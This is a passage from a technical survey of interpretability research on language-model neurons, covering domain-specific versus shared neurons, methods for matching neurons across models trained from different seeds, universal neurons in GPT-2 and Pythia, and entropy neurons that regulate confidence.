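| 0.05% | 0.025 | 12.8 | 2.4 | 96 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| 0.1% | 0.05 | 12.9 | 3.0 | 60 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| 1% | 0.5 | 9.8 | 4.7 | 9 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| 5% | 2.6 | 14.1 | 10.2 | 4 | 0.21 | 0.14 |

As the sets grow, the corrected overlap nearly triples across domains but hardly changes within them. The overlap across domains falls from 96 to 4 times chance, but this does not show that the sharing disappears, because the maximum possible multiple also falls, from 4,000 at the top 0.05 per cent to 39 at the top 5 per cent. Han and colleagues note that large sets overlap more by chance, but chance accounts for only part of the rise in overlap. The neurons with the most influence on the answer are fairly specific to a domain, and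 those with moderate influence are much less so.

Zeroing larger sets of neurons also damages more tasks. When Onami and colleagues zeroed the top 1 per cent instead of the top 0.5 per cent, nearly all tasks failed in every model. The Qwen3 models had shown almost no specialisation at 0.5 per cent, but at 0.3 per cent some sets affected only their own task.

Wang and colleagues deliberately excluded shared neurons from their selection by skipping code neurons that also rank high on Wikipedia text and taking the next ones on the list.

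Filtering out neurons that also rank high on Wikipedia helps find those that matter only for code, but it makes the remaining overlap useless as a measure of sharing. Suppose the top 100 neurons for code and the top 100 for emotion share 30, a Jaccard overlap of 18 per cent. If 24 of those 30 also rank high on Wikipedia, the filter replaces them in both lists. If none of the replacements match, the lists share only 6 neurons and the overlap drops to 3 per cent, so the two domains look almost separate even though the model has not changed.

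Comparing paired prompts has a similar effect without an explicit filter. It excludes neurons that are always active, but it also excludes neurons that detect a property both prompts share, such as being a question about a person, even if the model uses that property in dozens of tasks. Activation rankings like the one in SelectInfer make the opposite error by counting both kinds of neurons as shared.

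### The best case for each reading

The evidence for specialisation comes mainly from interventions. In six capable models, neurons that distinguish between answers in one domain have little effect on the choice of answer in other domains. This also holds when the language neurons are set to zero, which removes any constant contribution they make. The legal study used a different score and found that, in its seven models, the neurons left after excluding the shared ones were also task-specific. Disabling RACE's filtered code neurons harmed mathematics somewhat but not general knowledge, which is also consistent with specialisation if code and mathematics belong to the same domain.

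Paired prompts may understate how much tasks share neurons, because the comparison removes whatever the two prompts have in common. Han and colleagues also scored neurons only at the last token, after the model had processed most of the prompt. Even so, the neurons they found for tasks from different domains overlapped 60 times more than chance, and the sharing grew as they included less influential neurons. In Qwen3-8B, a few hundred shared neurons accounted for most of the damage that disabling one task's neurons did to other tasks, so at least some shared neurons matter.

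The specialised reading is better supported for the most influential neurons, because always-active neurons could explain most of the evidence for sharing but not the separation between domains. It is still unclear whether any of the shared neurons compute one feature for several kinds of reasoning, because neither Han and colleagues nor Onami and colleagues examined which inputs activate them. The best candidates are the 80 or so neurons that two tasks from different domains share in Mistral-Small. Each of them changes with the correct answer in both tasks, so it cannot simply output a constant. If one ranked high for both addition and emotion, we could check whether the prompts that raise its activation in each task have anything in common.

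## Matching neurons between models trained from different seeds

The roughly 80 neurons that tasks from two different domains share in Mistral-Small would be more useful to study if a Mistral-Small retrained from a different seed had them too. To check, researchers have to find each neuron's counterpart in the new model, where the neurons are in a different, arbitrary order. They usually run both models on the same text and record every neuron's activation on every token. They then correlate each neuron's activations in one model with those of every candidate in the other, and choose the candidate with the highest correlation as the match. Correlation ignores scale, so a neuron still matches its counterpart perfectly if its activations are twice as large and its output weights are half the size.

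### Early searches in vision and translation networks

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four copies of an image classifier from different random starting weights. The copies were almost equally accurate, at 58.65 to 58.84 per cent. Li and colleagues ran them on the same images and correlated each unit with every unit in the same layer of another copy. (In the layers they compared, a unit is a learned filter applied across the whole image.)

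Some filters had nearly perfect counterparts, with correlations close to 1, and others had none. In the first layer, 17 per cent of the filters had no match above 0.5. That share rose to 37, 63 and 92 per cent in the next three layers, then fell to 75 per cent in the fifth. The fourth layer has four times as many filters as the first, so a lack of candidates doesn't explain its poorer matches. When Li and colleagues tried mutual information, which can detect relationships that correlation misses, seven of the eight best-matched pairs in the first layer stayed the same.

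Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, applied the idea to language. They reasoned that if several models learn the same neuron independently, it is probably important. They trained 18 LSTMs, a type of recurrent network. Fifteen translated from English, three for each of five target languages, and the other three reproduced the English input. The three models for each language were trained on different sentences, so they differed in more than their seeds.

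Bau and colleagues scored the 500 neurons in the top layer of each model's encoder, the part that reads the English sentence. Two of their scores use the correlation $\rho$ between neuron $i$ and neuron $j$ of another model $m$:

$$\mathrm{MaxCorr}(i) = \max_{m}\max_{j}\lvert\rho_{ij}^{m}\rvert, \qquad \mathrm{MinCorr}(i) = \min_{m}\max_{j}\lvert\rho_{ij}^{m}\rvert$$

A neuron has a high MaxCorr if it has a good match in at least one other model, and a high MinCorr only if it has a good match in every other model. In an English–Spanish model, setting the 50 neurons ranked highest by either score to zero lowered BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, by 15 to 20 points. Zeroing the bottom 50 lowered it by only 2 to 3 points.

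The two scores can rank the same neuron differently. In each of the 15 translation models, Bau and colleagues identified the neuron that best detected text inside parentheses, quotes or brackets. These neurons had a median rank of 11th out of 500 by MaxCorr but 59th by MinCorr. The training task also affected the matches. A verb-tense neuron in an English–Arabic model had matches with correlations of 0.66 and 0.57 in the other two English–Arabic models. In the models that only copied English, its best absolute correlations were 0.33, 0.19 and 0.03.

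Ignoring the sign of the correlation makes sense for an LSTM, because flipping the sign of a neuron's output and of the weights applied to it leaves the network's function unchanged. The sign matters for MLP neurons, because ReLU and similar functions treat positive and negative inputs differently. If one MLP neuron is active exactly when another is inactive, the two respond to different inputs, so later studies of MLP neurons use the highest positive correlation.

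### What duplicate neurons do to the matches

Taking the best match allows several neurons in one model to share a counterpart in the other. One-to-one assignment instead pairs every neuron with a different partner and maximises the sum of the correlations. The two methods give different results when a model has near-duplicate neurons. Suppose model A has two neurons that respond to commas, while model B has one comma neuron and one that does something else. The correlations are as follows.

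| | B1 (commas) | B2 (something else) |
|---|---|---|
| A1 (commas) | 0.92 | 0.05 |
| A2 (commas) | 0.90 | 0.10 |

With best matches, A1 and A2 both go to B1, and the average correlation is 0.91. One-to-one assignment pairs A1 with B1 and A2 with B2, which lowers the average to 0.51. A2 then seems to have no counterpart in model B, although B has a comma neuron. Li and colleagues suspected that this happened in their networks. They suggested that one network might use six filters for faces and another only five, leaving the sixth with an almost unrelated partner.

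With best matching, the similarity of two models depends on which one we start from. If we start from model B instead, the best matches are 0.92 and 0.10, which average 0.51. Best matching also favours wide networks, because a large enough network can look similar to any other. Khosla and Williams (2023) give an example in *Soft Matching Distance*. Networks X and Y have three neurons each and nothing in common, while network Z has six neurons and closely resembles both. The average best match is 0 from X to Y, but 1 from X to Z and from Y to Z.

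They propose soft matching, which also works for networks of different sizes:

$$s = \max_{P}\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}\,\rho_{ij}$$

The weight $P_{ij}$ measures how strongly neurons $i$ and $j$ match. Each neuron has a total weight of $1/N_x$ in the first network and $1/N_y$ in the second, where $N_x$ and $N_y$ are the networks' sizes. Half of Z's neurons resemble those of X, and the other half take up the remaining weight, so the score between X and Z is 0.5. For networks of equal size, soft matching gives the same score as one-to-one assignment. *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport* (2025) extends the method to match both neurons and whole layers at once, so it can compare networks of different depths.

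Best matching is better for testing whether a particular neuron recurs, because the neuron can still be matched if a duplicate in its own model has the same counterpart. One-to-one or soft matching is better for counting the distinct functions two models share. The GPT-2 studies below use best matching, so five near-duplicate neurons with the same function can add five to their totals.

### Correcting for the size of the search

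The best of many candidates will correlate with a neuron to some extent even if none is a real counterpart. GPT2-medium has 98,304 MLP neurons, and the largest of that many independent chance correlations is typically about 4.4 standard deviations above zero. Chance correlations have a standard deviation of about 0.03 on 1,000 independent tokens, so the best match would reach about 0.14, compared with only about 0.0004 on 100 million.

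More text does not solve the whole problem, because neurons with different functions can still be weakly correlated. For instance, many of them may be slightly more active on rare words. If such weak influences give unrelated pairs correlations with a standard deviation of 0.05, the highest correlation among 98,304 unrelated candidates would be about 0.22, however much text we used.

Gurnee and colleagues correct for this with a second search, in which they multiply the activations of each layer in the other model by a random matrix. This approximately rotates the activations, so each candidate becomes a random blend of that layer's neurons. The number of candidates stays the same, and the blends still reflect broad influences such as word frequency, but they no longer closely match any single neuron. If a layer's 3,072 neurons were independent and varied equally, the best of 3,072 random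 blends would have a correlation of only about 0.06 with any given neuron in the layer.

The excess correlation of neuron $i$ is its best correlation with the original neurons minus its best correlation with the blends, averaged over the other models:

$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m \in M}\Big(\max_j \rho_{ij}^{m} - \max_j \bar\rho_{ij}^{\,m}\Big)$$

Here $M$ is the set of other models, and $\bar\rho$ is the correlation with a blend. The table compares three hypothetical neurons from model a with models b to e.

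| Neuron | Best match in b | in c | in d | in e | Average | Average best blend | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.58 |
| Q | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| R | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

With a threshold of 0.5, only P counts as universal. Q has excellent counterparts in two models and none in the other two. R has a fairly good counterpart in every model, but random blends also match it quite well, perhaps because it tracks something that affects much of the layer. The correction can therefore exclude a neuron that recurs across models. It measures only how much better a single neuron matches than a random direction does, so a low corrected score doesn't show that the other model lacks a counterpart.

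### The share of universal neurons in GPT-2

Gurnee and colleagues applied this measure to one GPT2-small and one GPT2-medium model, comparing each with four others of the same size trained from different seeds. They measured activations on 100 million tokens from the Pile, a large collection of texts. Storing the activations of two GPT2-medium models on that much text would take about 40 terabytes. They avoided this by calculating each correlation from running totals:

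$$\rho_{xy} = \frac{\sum x_t y_t - n\bar x\bar y}{\sqrt{\sum x_t^2 - n\bar x^2}\,\sqrt{\sum y_t^2 - n\bar y^2}}$$

where $x_t$ and $y_t$ are the two neurons' activations on token $t$ and $n$ is the number of tokens. The program only has to keep a sum and a sum of squares for each neuron, plus a sum of products for each pair. There are still 9.7 billion pairs for two GPT2-medium models.

They called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5, though they acknowledged that no threshold is principled. They also ran the experiment on Pythia-160M, a model from another family. The table's neuron counts for GPT2-small and Pythia-160M are calculated from the percentages.

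| Model | MLP neurons | Universal (%) | Universal neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-small | 36,864 | 4.16 | about 1,530 |
| GPT2-medium | 98,304 | 1.23 | 1,253 |
| Pythia-160M | 36,864 | 1.26 | about 460 |

The count for GPT2-medium gives 1.27 per cent, not the stated 1.23, a difference too small to matter. In all three models, at least 95 per cent of neurons fell short of the threshold, even though the versions compared differed in little besides the seed.

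Because the excess correlation is an average, a neuron could pass with excellent matches in three models and none in the fourth. For each neuron in GPT2-medium, Gurnee and colleagues compared the best match in the most similar model with the best match in the least similar one. The difference in correlation averaged 0.049 for all neurons and 0.105 for universal ones, so neurons like Q, which recur in some models but not others, seem to be rare.

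The universal neurons probably outnumber the distinct functions they represent. Gurnee and colleagues found many that seemed to be duplicates, including 105 that respond to the marker at the beginning of a text. Few of these neurons had nearly identical weights, so they may respond alike to common patterns and differently to rare ones. Alternatively, the model may average several imperfect copies to reduce errors.

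Matched neurons also tend to be at similar depths, even though the search covered every layer of the other model. Li and colleagues had assumed this correspondence and compared only units in the same layer. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that future studies of larger models could save computation by searching only nearby layers. For a model with 24 layers, searching the same layer and its immediate neighbours would require computing only 12 per cent of the correlations. The search through the random blends would have to cover the same layers, since a smaller search also lowers the best correlation expected by chance.

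### How the threshold and the definition change the share

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed universal neurons during training. They used five GPT2-small models from the same public collection as Gurnee and colleagues, so they did not test new seeds. They calculated excess correlations on 5 million tokens at 25, 50 and 75 per cent of training. The table shows the percentage of neurons that were universal at three thresholds.

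| Training steps | Threshold 0.4 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58 | 4.74 | 2.00 |
| 200,000 | 10.99 | 5.56 | 2.35 |
| 300,000 | 11.33 | 5.71 | 2.41 |

The share of neurons counted as universal depends far more on the threshold than on the amount of training. At 300,000 steps, lowering the threshold from 0.6 to 0.4 makes the share almost five times as large, while tripling the number of steps raises it by only a fifth. Most universal neurons therefore appear within the first quarter of training, though the results do not show exactly when.

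More than 80 per cent of universal neurons were still universal at the next checkpoint. The rate was above 90 per cent in the last two layers and lower in layers 3 to 5. Some of the neurons that lost the label may barely have changed. The threshold was a correlation of 0.5, and at 300,000 steps 58 per cent of universal neurons were below 0.6, so a small shift could have reclassified many of them.

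The share of 5.71 per cent is also higher than Gurnee and colleagues' 4.16 per cent, although both studies used the same threshold and type of model. One reason is that Nandan and colleagues scored each pair of models separately and averaged the percentages, while Gurnee and colleagues averaged each neuron's score over four models before applying the threshold. If the best blend for Q has a correlation of 0.20 in every model, Q's excess is 0.70 and 0.68 in the first two comparisons and about 0.1 in the others. Q then counts as universal in two of the four pairs, but not when its scores are averaged first.

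This difference in definition probably explains only a small part of the gap. Scoring pairs separately tends to raise the share because more neurons lie just below the threshold than just above it, so variation between pairs moves more neurons above the threshold than below it. If matches vary between models about as much in GPT2-small as in GPT2-medium, the effect should be less than half a percentage point, compared with a gap of 1.55 points. The earlier checkpoints do not explain the gap, since the share was still rising. The choice of tokens may contribute, since Gurnee and colleagues excluded padding, line breaks and the beginning-of-text marker, while Nandan and colleagues do not report excluding any tokens.

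A percentage of universal neurons therefore means little unless we know the threshold, the text, and whether the scores come from single pairs or an average. For GPT2-small, reasonable choices give from about 2 to 11 per cent.

### What a low correlation can mean

A neuron below the threshold may have no counterpart in the other model. But the other model may also divide the same job between several neurons. Suppose a neuron in one model is active on every comma, while another model has $m$ neurons that are each active on a different $1/m$ of the commas. If commas are fairly rare and all the neurons simply switch on or off, the best correlation is about

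$$\rho \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{m}}$$

which is 0.71 for two neurons, 0.58 for three and 0.50 for four. After subtracting a best blend of 0.2, a division between three neurons is already enough to fall below 0.5. Yet the sum of the three matches the original neuron perfectly.

To detect such cases, we can try to predict a neuron from several neurons in the other model. Li and colleagues did this with an L1 penalty, which forces most of the weights to zero. In the first layer of their image classifiers, they could predict a filter from an average of 4.7 of the other network's 96 filters. In the second layer, they used an average of 2.5. These predictions were imperfect but nearly as accurate as those that used every filter. So some filters with no one-to-one match correspond to a small group of filters in the other network.

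From the third layer on, the predictions were poor even without a penalty. In the fourth layer, the error was 0.478 without a penalty and 0.488 with one strong enough to remove almost all the weights. The method may have failed there, since a mild penalty reduced the error to 0.423. Li and colleagues say they do not fully understand why these layers were so hard to predict. It is unclear whether the filters had no counterpart or the method could not find one.

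Bau and colleagues also ranked neurons by how well all the neurons of another model, taken together, could predict them. Several of the top ten neurons by this measure mainly reflected the current word, while the top neurons by MinCorr mostly tracked position in the sentence. Bau and colleagues suggest that models spread information about a word over several neurons but can represent position with only a few. If so, a search for single matching neurons would miss more of the information about words than about position.

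Correlation can also be low because two neurons agree only on rare inputs. Suppose both output 5.0 on medical terms, and elsewhere vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of 0.3. If medical terms make up 1 per cent of the tokens, the correlation is about 0.73. If they make up 0.01 per cent, it falls to 0.03, although the neurons still agree perfectly on those terms. Measuring the correlation on medical articles alone would reveal the match. The measured share of universal neurons therefore depends on the mix of texts, and neurons that respond to rare subjects are the easiest to miss.

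Highly correlated neurons can still differ. Two neurons that respond to commas can have a correlation above 0.9 even if only one of them also responds to a few rare surnames, because the surnames appear too rarely to change the correlation much. High correlation shows that the neurons agree on the inputs that contribute most to their variation. It also doesn't measure their output weights, so two matched neurons could affect their models' predictions in different ways.

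### Larger models and new seeds

Gurnee and colleagues suggested that the share of universal neurons might fall as models grow, since it was much lower in GPT2-medium than in GPT2-small. But size may not be the whole explanation, because their third model, Pythia-160M, has as many layers and neurons as GPT2-small and a share close to that of GPT2-medium. Pythia-160M also differs from GPT2-small in its training text, in how it encodes word positions and in being trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. GPT2-small also has more neurons with similar weights, and such duplicates may have raised its share. Gurnee and colleagues studied only these three models and left the question open.

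Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, studied much larger models, with up to 30 billion parameters. They compared models from different families, such as Pythia and Qwen2.5, on about 10 million tokens per pair. They counted two neurons as matched if each was the other's best match. This limits the effect of duplicate neurons, because only one of several copies in one model can pair with a given neuron in the other.

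The number of matched neurons followed a power law:

$$|\mathcal{R}| = c\,x^{\alpha}$$

where $x$ is the average number of neurons in the two models and $\alpha$ was between about 0.5 and 0.7. The number of matches therefore grows more slowly than the models do. Between the smallest models, with about 40,000 neurons, and the largest, with about 2 million, an exponent of 0.6 means about ten times as many matches. As a share of all neurons, the matches shrink to about a fifth of what they were.

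Dravid and colleagues explain this as competition for a limited number of neurons. The most useful features each get their own neuron, and these neurons tend to recur in other models. Each remaining neuron mixes several features, and the mixture can differ between networks. As models grow, more features get their own neuron, but the number of mixed features grows even faster.

Their criterion has no minimum correlation, so many matches could be due to chance. If the correlations between two models with $N$ neurons each were independent random numbers, each pair would be mutual best matches with probability $1/(2N-1)$. With $N^2$ pairs, that gives about $N/2$ matches, or half of all neurons. Real correlations are far from independent, and in untrained networks Dravid and colleagues found few matches and no systematic increase with size. The trend also disappeared in trained networks when they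 disrupted the alignment of the inputs. These controls make chance an unlikely explanation for the power law, but the shares of matched neurons still cannot be compared with those of Gurnee and colleagues.

The results suggest that recurring neurons make up a smaller share of larger models. They do not isolate the effect of a new seed in a large model, because they compare model families, which also differ in architecture and training data. Those differences could matter more as models grow, which would lower the share even if retrained copies of the same model stayed equally similar.

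All the transformer results so far concern MLP neurons. Matches between representation neurons appear weaker. *SharedSAE* (2026) paired each coordinate of the residual stream with its best match in another model and found a median absolute correlation of 0.14. Both this result and the higher average that de Varda and colleagues found come from comparing different models. Changing only the seed is a smaller change, so retrained copies of one model could match better.

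*PolyPythias* (2025) provides ten training runs at each of five sizes, which researchers could use to separate the effect of size from the effect of the seed. Calculating excess correlations at every size, with the same text and threshold, would show whether the share of universal neurons falls as models grow. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) provides retrained copies of BERT, the model used in many of the probing studies in earlier sections. These copies also differ in behaviour. On a measure of gender bias, the average scores of individual seeds varied by 0.11, about twice the 0.05 expected if the pre-training seed made no difference.

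Anyone using the PolyPythias models has to check what each seed changed. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that the released checkpoints labelled "weight-seed" share the same initial weights and data order. Neurons in two of these checkpoints could match simply because they started out identical, which would greatly overstate how many recur across seeds. This problem does not apply to the suite's full-seed runs.

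## Whether the recurring neurons serve many tasks

A neuron might recur in retrained models because many tasks depend on it, or because it responds to something narrow but common, such as the comma. Either kind would count as universal. Gurnee and colleagues studied what their universal neurons respond to and how those neurons affect the output, but they didn't rank neurons by task, so their results only suggest which neurons could serve many tasks.

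### Large weights and rare activation

Gurnee and colleagues found that universal neurons usually had larger weights than other neurons in the same layer. Training penalised large weights, so these neurons probably do something useful enough to offset the penalty. They also had strongly negative input biases, which keep a neuron off unless its input matches its weights well, and were active on fewer tokens.

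Their inputs to the nonlinearity also had high skew, meaning that the extreme values were mostly positive, and high kurtosis, meaning that extreme values were more common than in a bell curve. For example, a neuron that receives a high value on 1 per cent of tokens and a fixed low value on the rest has a skew of 9.8 and a kurtosis of 98. A bell curve has a skew of 0 and a kurtosis of 3, and the non-universal neurons were usually close to those values.

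By contrast, in the three models Gurnee and colleagues studied, almost all neurons that were active on most tokens had input and output weights pointing in nearly opposite directions. Most of these neurons were in the first quarter of the layers, and they had low excess correlations. Gurnee and colleagues do not fully understand this pattern. The low correlations may arise because GELU, the smooth version of ReLU in these models, leaves large positive inputs almost unchanged. A neuron whose input is always well above zero is therefore nearly linear, so its axis is not special and random combinations of neurons can match it about as well as a single neuron can.

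Most universal neurons are therefore not the always-active neurons that complicate comparisons between tasks. A rarely active neuron can still serve many tasks. For example, a neuron that detects plurals is off on most tokens, but plurals occur in nearly every kind of text.

### What the neurons respond to

To sort universal neurons into families, Gurnee and colleagues wrote several hundred automatic tests, such as whether a token contains a digit. They then calculated how much of a neuron's variance each test explains:

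$$1 - \frac{(1-\beta)\,\sigma^2(\mathbf{v}\mid y=0) + \beta\,\sigma^2(\mathbf{v}\mid y=1)}{\sigma^2(\mathbf{v})}$$

Here $\mathbf{v}$ holds the neuron's activations, $y$ is 1 for tokens that pass the test, and $\beta$ is the fraction that pass. Suppose 5 per cent of tokens are plural nouns, and a neuron's activation averages 2.0 on them with a standard deviation of 0.5, and 0 on other tokens with a standard deviation of 0.2. Its total variance is 0.24 and the average variance within the two groups is 0.05, so the test explains 79 per cent of the variance.

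The table lists the main families of recurring neurons. The last column is a judgement about which tasks each family could serve, since nobody has measured this.

| Family | What activates the neuron | Where it is common | Tasks it could serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single token | One word or piece of a word | First two layers | Those that depend on that word |
| Letter | A single letter and, more weakly, tokens that begin with it | A subgroup of the single-token family | Spelling, alphabetical order |
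| Previous token | The token before the current one, such as a comma | Layers 4 to 6 | Punctuation, phrase boundaries |
| Position | Place in the text | Layers 0 to 2 | Any that depend on order or length |
| Syntax | Negation, plurals, verb forms | Throughout | Many grammatical tasks, and some about meaning |
| Topic | Medical text, places in Canada, text not in English | No clear pattern reported | Many tasks on one subject |

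Single-token neurons were the most common type, and they are mostly narrow. A neuron for "on" is active in almost any long text, but few answers depend on whether "on" occurred. These neurons do add detail that a token's embedding may lack. The word "on" can have up to four tokens, depending on capitalisation and whether a space comes first, and some near-duplicate neurons respond to these versions differently. As a group, single-token neurons may support every task by helping the model recognise words.

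Letter neurons are even narrower, and Gurnee and colleagues found universal ones for 18 of the 26 letters. Previous-token neurons probably matter in more situations, because a comma can end a clause, separate items in a list or divide the digits of a number. But the neuron responds only to the comma's presence, and later layers have to determine its role.

Any text can activate position neurons, but the usual methods rank them too low or too high. Attribution patching compares two prompts of the same length, so a position neuron normally has the same activation in both and scores zero. With a probe, a position neuron can score too high. For example, if the verbs in a dataset tend to come later in the sentence than the nouns, the neuron will help to separate them.

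Syntax neurons are the best candidates for reuse across tasks, because one syntactic feature can affect different decisions. The plural neuron from the first section is one example. A negation neuron could help to judge sentiment and to decide whether one sentence contradicts another. Topic neurons could also be reused, but only within a subject. A medical neuron might help to answer questions about drugs and to summarise clinical trials, but not help with the same tasks in law.

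### What the neurons do to the output

Multiplying a neuron's output weights by the unembedding matrix, which turns the final residual-stream vector into a logit for each possible next token, shows how much the neuron directly raises or lowers each logit. Almost all universal neurons in the later layers had one of three patterns. Prediction neurons raise the logits of a related set of tokens, such as the years from 1700 to 2050, and have little effect on most others. Suppression neurons lower the logits of a related set, such as tokens that contain an opening parenthesis. Partition neurons raise the logits of one part of the vocabulary, such as tokens that begin with a space, and lower the rest.

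In all five GPT2-medium models, prediction neurons became more common after about the middle layer, but suppression neurons outnumbered them at the very end. Gurnee and colleagues found largely the same pattern in five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters. This stability is looser than matching activations, because two models can have similar numbers of suppression neurons in each layer without suppressing the same tokens.

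Suppression neurons were active far more often when the next token belonged to the set they suppress. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that these neurons respond when such a token is plausible but uncertain, and that several neurons with independent errors combine to give a better estimate. A neuron that acts on year tokens could then help with history questions, citations and dates. It would rank high for all three because their answers contain years, whether or not the model processes the tasks in the same way. Testing whether a neuron does more than shape the answer requires tasks with different kinds of answers.

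Some universal neurons act on attention heads instead. A head's attention weights add up to 1, and heads often put most of their attention on the marker at the beginning of the text. In GPT2-medium, the vector that the median head reads from this marker is 19.4 times shorter than its average for other tokens. If a head gives half its attention to the marker and half to a word whose vector has length 10, its output has a length of about 5. If a neuron then raises the marker's share to 90 per cent, the length falls to about 1, which nearly turns the head off.

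Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron in layer 4 that reduces the output of an attention head in layer 5. When they deleted the neuron's positive activations from the head's input, the head paid less attention to the start-of-text marker and its output grew. The number of tasks such a neuron serves depends on what the head does. If the head helps to copy names, the neuron could affect the model's predictions in stories, news reports and lists of authors, but only by controlling when the head copies.

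### How an entropy neuron lowers confidence

One neuron in the last layer of GPT2-medium had unusually large weights, the 15th largest in the model, yet its direct effect on the logits varied less from token to token than that of any other neuron. Raising every logit by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the neuron seemed to do almost nothing. Gurnee and colleagues proposed that it works through the final layer normalisation, which rescales the residual-stream vector before the unembedding:

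$$\mathrm{LN}(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{\mathbf{x} - \mathrm{mean}(\mathbf{x})}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(\mathbf{x}) + \epsilon}}$$

If the neuron adds a long vector in a direction that the unembedding ignores, it contributes nothing directly to the logits. But it increases the variance, so the normalisation divides everything else by a larger number.

Suppose the part of $\mathbf{x}$ that affects the logits has length 10 and gives three tokens logits of 4, 2 and 0. Their probabilities are 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. An entropy neuron adds a vector of length 10 at right angles to this part, which increases the total length to about 14.1. The logits shrink to 2.83, 1.41 and 0, and the probabilities become 0.77, 0.19 and 0.05. The first token is still the most likely, but the entropy, which measures how spread out the probabilities are, rises from 0.44 to 0.66.

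When Gurnee and colleagues set the neuron to larger values, the entropy rose and the ranking of the tokens hardly changed. They also found a neuron with nearly opposite output weights that lowers the entropy. However, raising the entropy neuron's activation sometimes lowered the entropy instead. Forcing a neuron to a fixed value also does not show what it does on ordinary text.

In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found that about a dozen of the 768 directions in GPT-2 small's residual stream have almost no effect on the logits, and that the entropy neurons write almost entirely in those directions. They replaced each neuron's activation with its mean and measured the change in loss twice, once normally and once with the normalisation's divisor held fixed. Holding the divisor fixed removed much of the effect for the six entropy neurons but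 made no significant difference for 100 random neurons.

Stolfo and colleagues found entropy neurons in most of the models they studied, including LLaMA2 7B. Normalisation explained about 80 per cent of the neurons' effect in GPT-2, LLaMA2 and Phi-2, but only about 40 per cent in Pythia and Gemma. Dropout during training enlarged the set of directions that the unembedding ignores, which may help such neurons form. The same role therefore recurs in different model families, but this doesn't establish that the neurons match in the sense of the previous section, because the researchers identified them by their weights and effects.

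In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) removed this mechanism from GPT-2 models. They replaced the variable divisor with a constant, one normalisation step at a time, while fine-tuning the models. Replacing any of the three strongest entropy neurons with its mean increased the loss in the original GPT2-medium, but had no effect in the version with constant divisors. Fine-tuning alone weakened the effect in a comparison model that kept its normalisation, but did not eliminate it. The modified model was also more confident, with an average entropy of 2.53 compared with 2.86. Baroni and colleagues think the loss of these neurons' effect is probably not the only cause.

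Stolfo and colleagues also found that one of the strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 small slightly increases the loss when the model is right and prevents large losses when it is confidently wrong. They tested the neuron on passages of 100 tokens repeated once. During the repeat, GPT-2 becomes very confident because it can copy the first half. Capping the neuron at its average from the first half cut the entropy by up to 70 per cent. When they switched off three induction heads, which are attention heads that detect repeated text, the neuron's activation fell nearly to its earlier level, so it appears to respond to these heads.

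In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) study entropy neurons in another situation, where the prompt contradicts what a model learned in training. They conclude that, in a range of language models, these neurons suppress copying from the prompt.

Entropy neurons come closest to serving any task, because every prediction passes through the final normalisation. However, attribution patching and accuracy after ablation can disagree about them. Attribution patching measures the difference between two logits, which falls from 2 to 1.41 in the example above, so an entropy neuron could rank high for many tasks if its activation differs between the paired prompts. But dividing all the logits by the same positive number never changes which is largest, so removing the neuron would not change accuracy through this mechanism. A study that ranks neurons by attribution should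 also report the model's accuracy and confidence after ablation.

Token-frequency neurons, which Stolfo and colleagues discovered, adjust confidence differently. They change each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency, which moves the model's predictions towards or away from the overall token frequencies. One such neuron in Pythia-410M moves them closer by suppressing common tokens, which the model otherwise predicts too often. These neurons could also affect nearly any task, but Stolfo and colleagues studied only next-token prediction and did not test either kind of neuron on question answering or reasoning.

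### Persistence and the missing control

Nandan and colleagues found that more than 80 per cent of universal neurons stayed universal between training checkpoints, compared with the roughly 6 per cent expected if universal neurons were selected at random at each checkpoint. This suggests that most keep their function once they acquire it. Persistence was slightly lower from 100,000 to 300,000 steps than between neighbouring checkpoints, so there is some gradual turnover. Because the share of universal neurons also grew, up to a third of those at the second checkpoint were new.

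Nandan and colleagues then set all the universal neurons to zero and measured how much the model's predictions changed, using the KL divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

where $P(x)$ and $Q(x)$ are the probabilities of token $x$ before and after the ablation. If a model gave two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the ablation changed them to 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence would be 0.23. Averaged over tokens, the divergence was large when they ablated the universal neurons. They report that ablating all the non-universal neurons produced "minimal change".

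That second result is hard to believe. Zeroing the non-universal neurons would remove about 34,760 of GPT2-small's 36,864 MLP neurons (94 per cent), including those active on most tokens. If the predictions stayed almost the same without retraining, that would be a far more surprising discovery than the importance of universal neurons.

The paper describes the control only as the non-universal neurons and doesn't mention a random sample the same size as the universal set. If Nandan and colleagues ablated a smaller sample, the result would be believable but would show only that universal neurons matter more than typical ones. Universal neurons have larger weights, so even that comparison should use control neurons with similar weights. The large effect of ablating universal neurons is credible, but the contrast with the other 94 per cent won't be until someone repeats the experiment with such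 a control.

Ablating only the first layer's universal neurons changed the predictions far more than ablating those of any deeper layer. Single-token neurons are common in the first layer, so the ablation may mainly have damaged the model's ability to recognise words. That would harm almost any task, so it would not show that the tasks share a more abstract feature.

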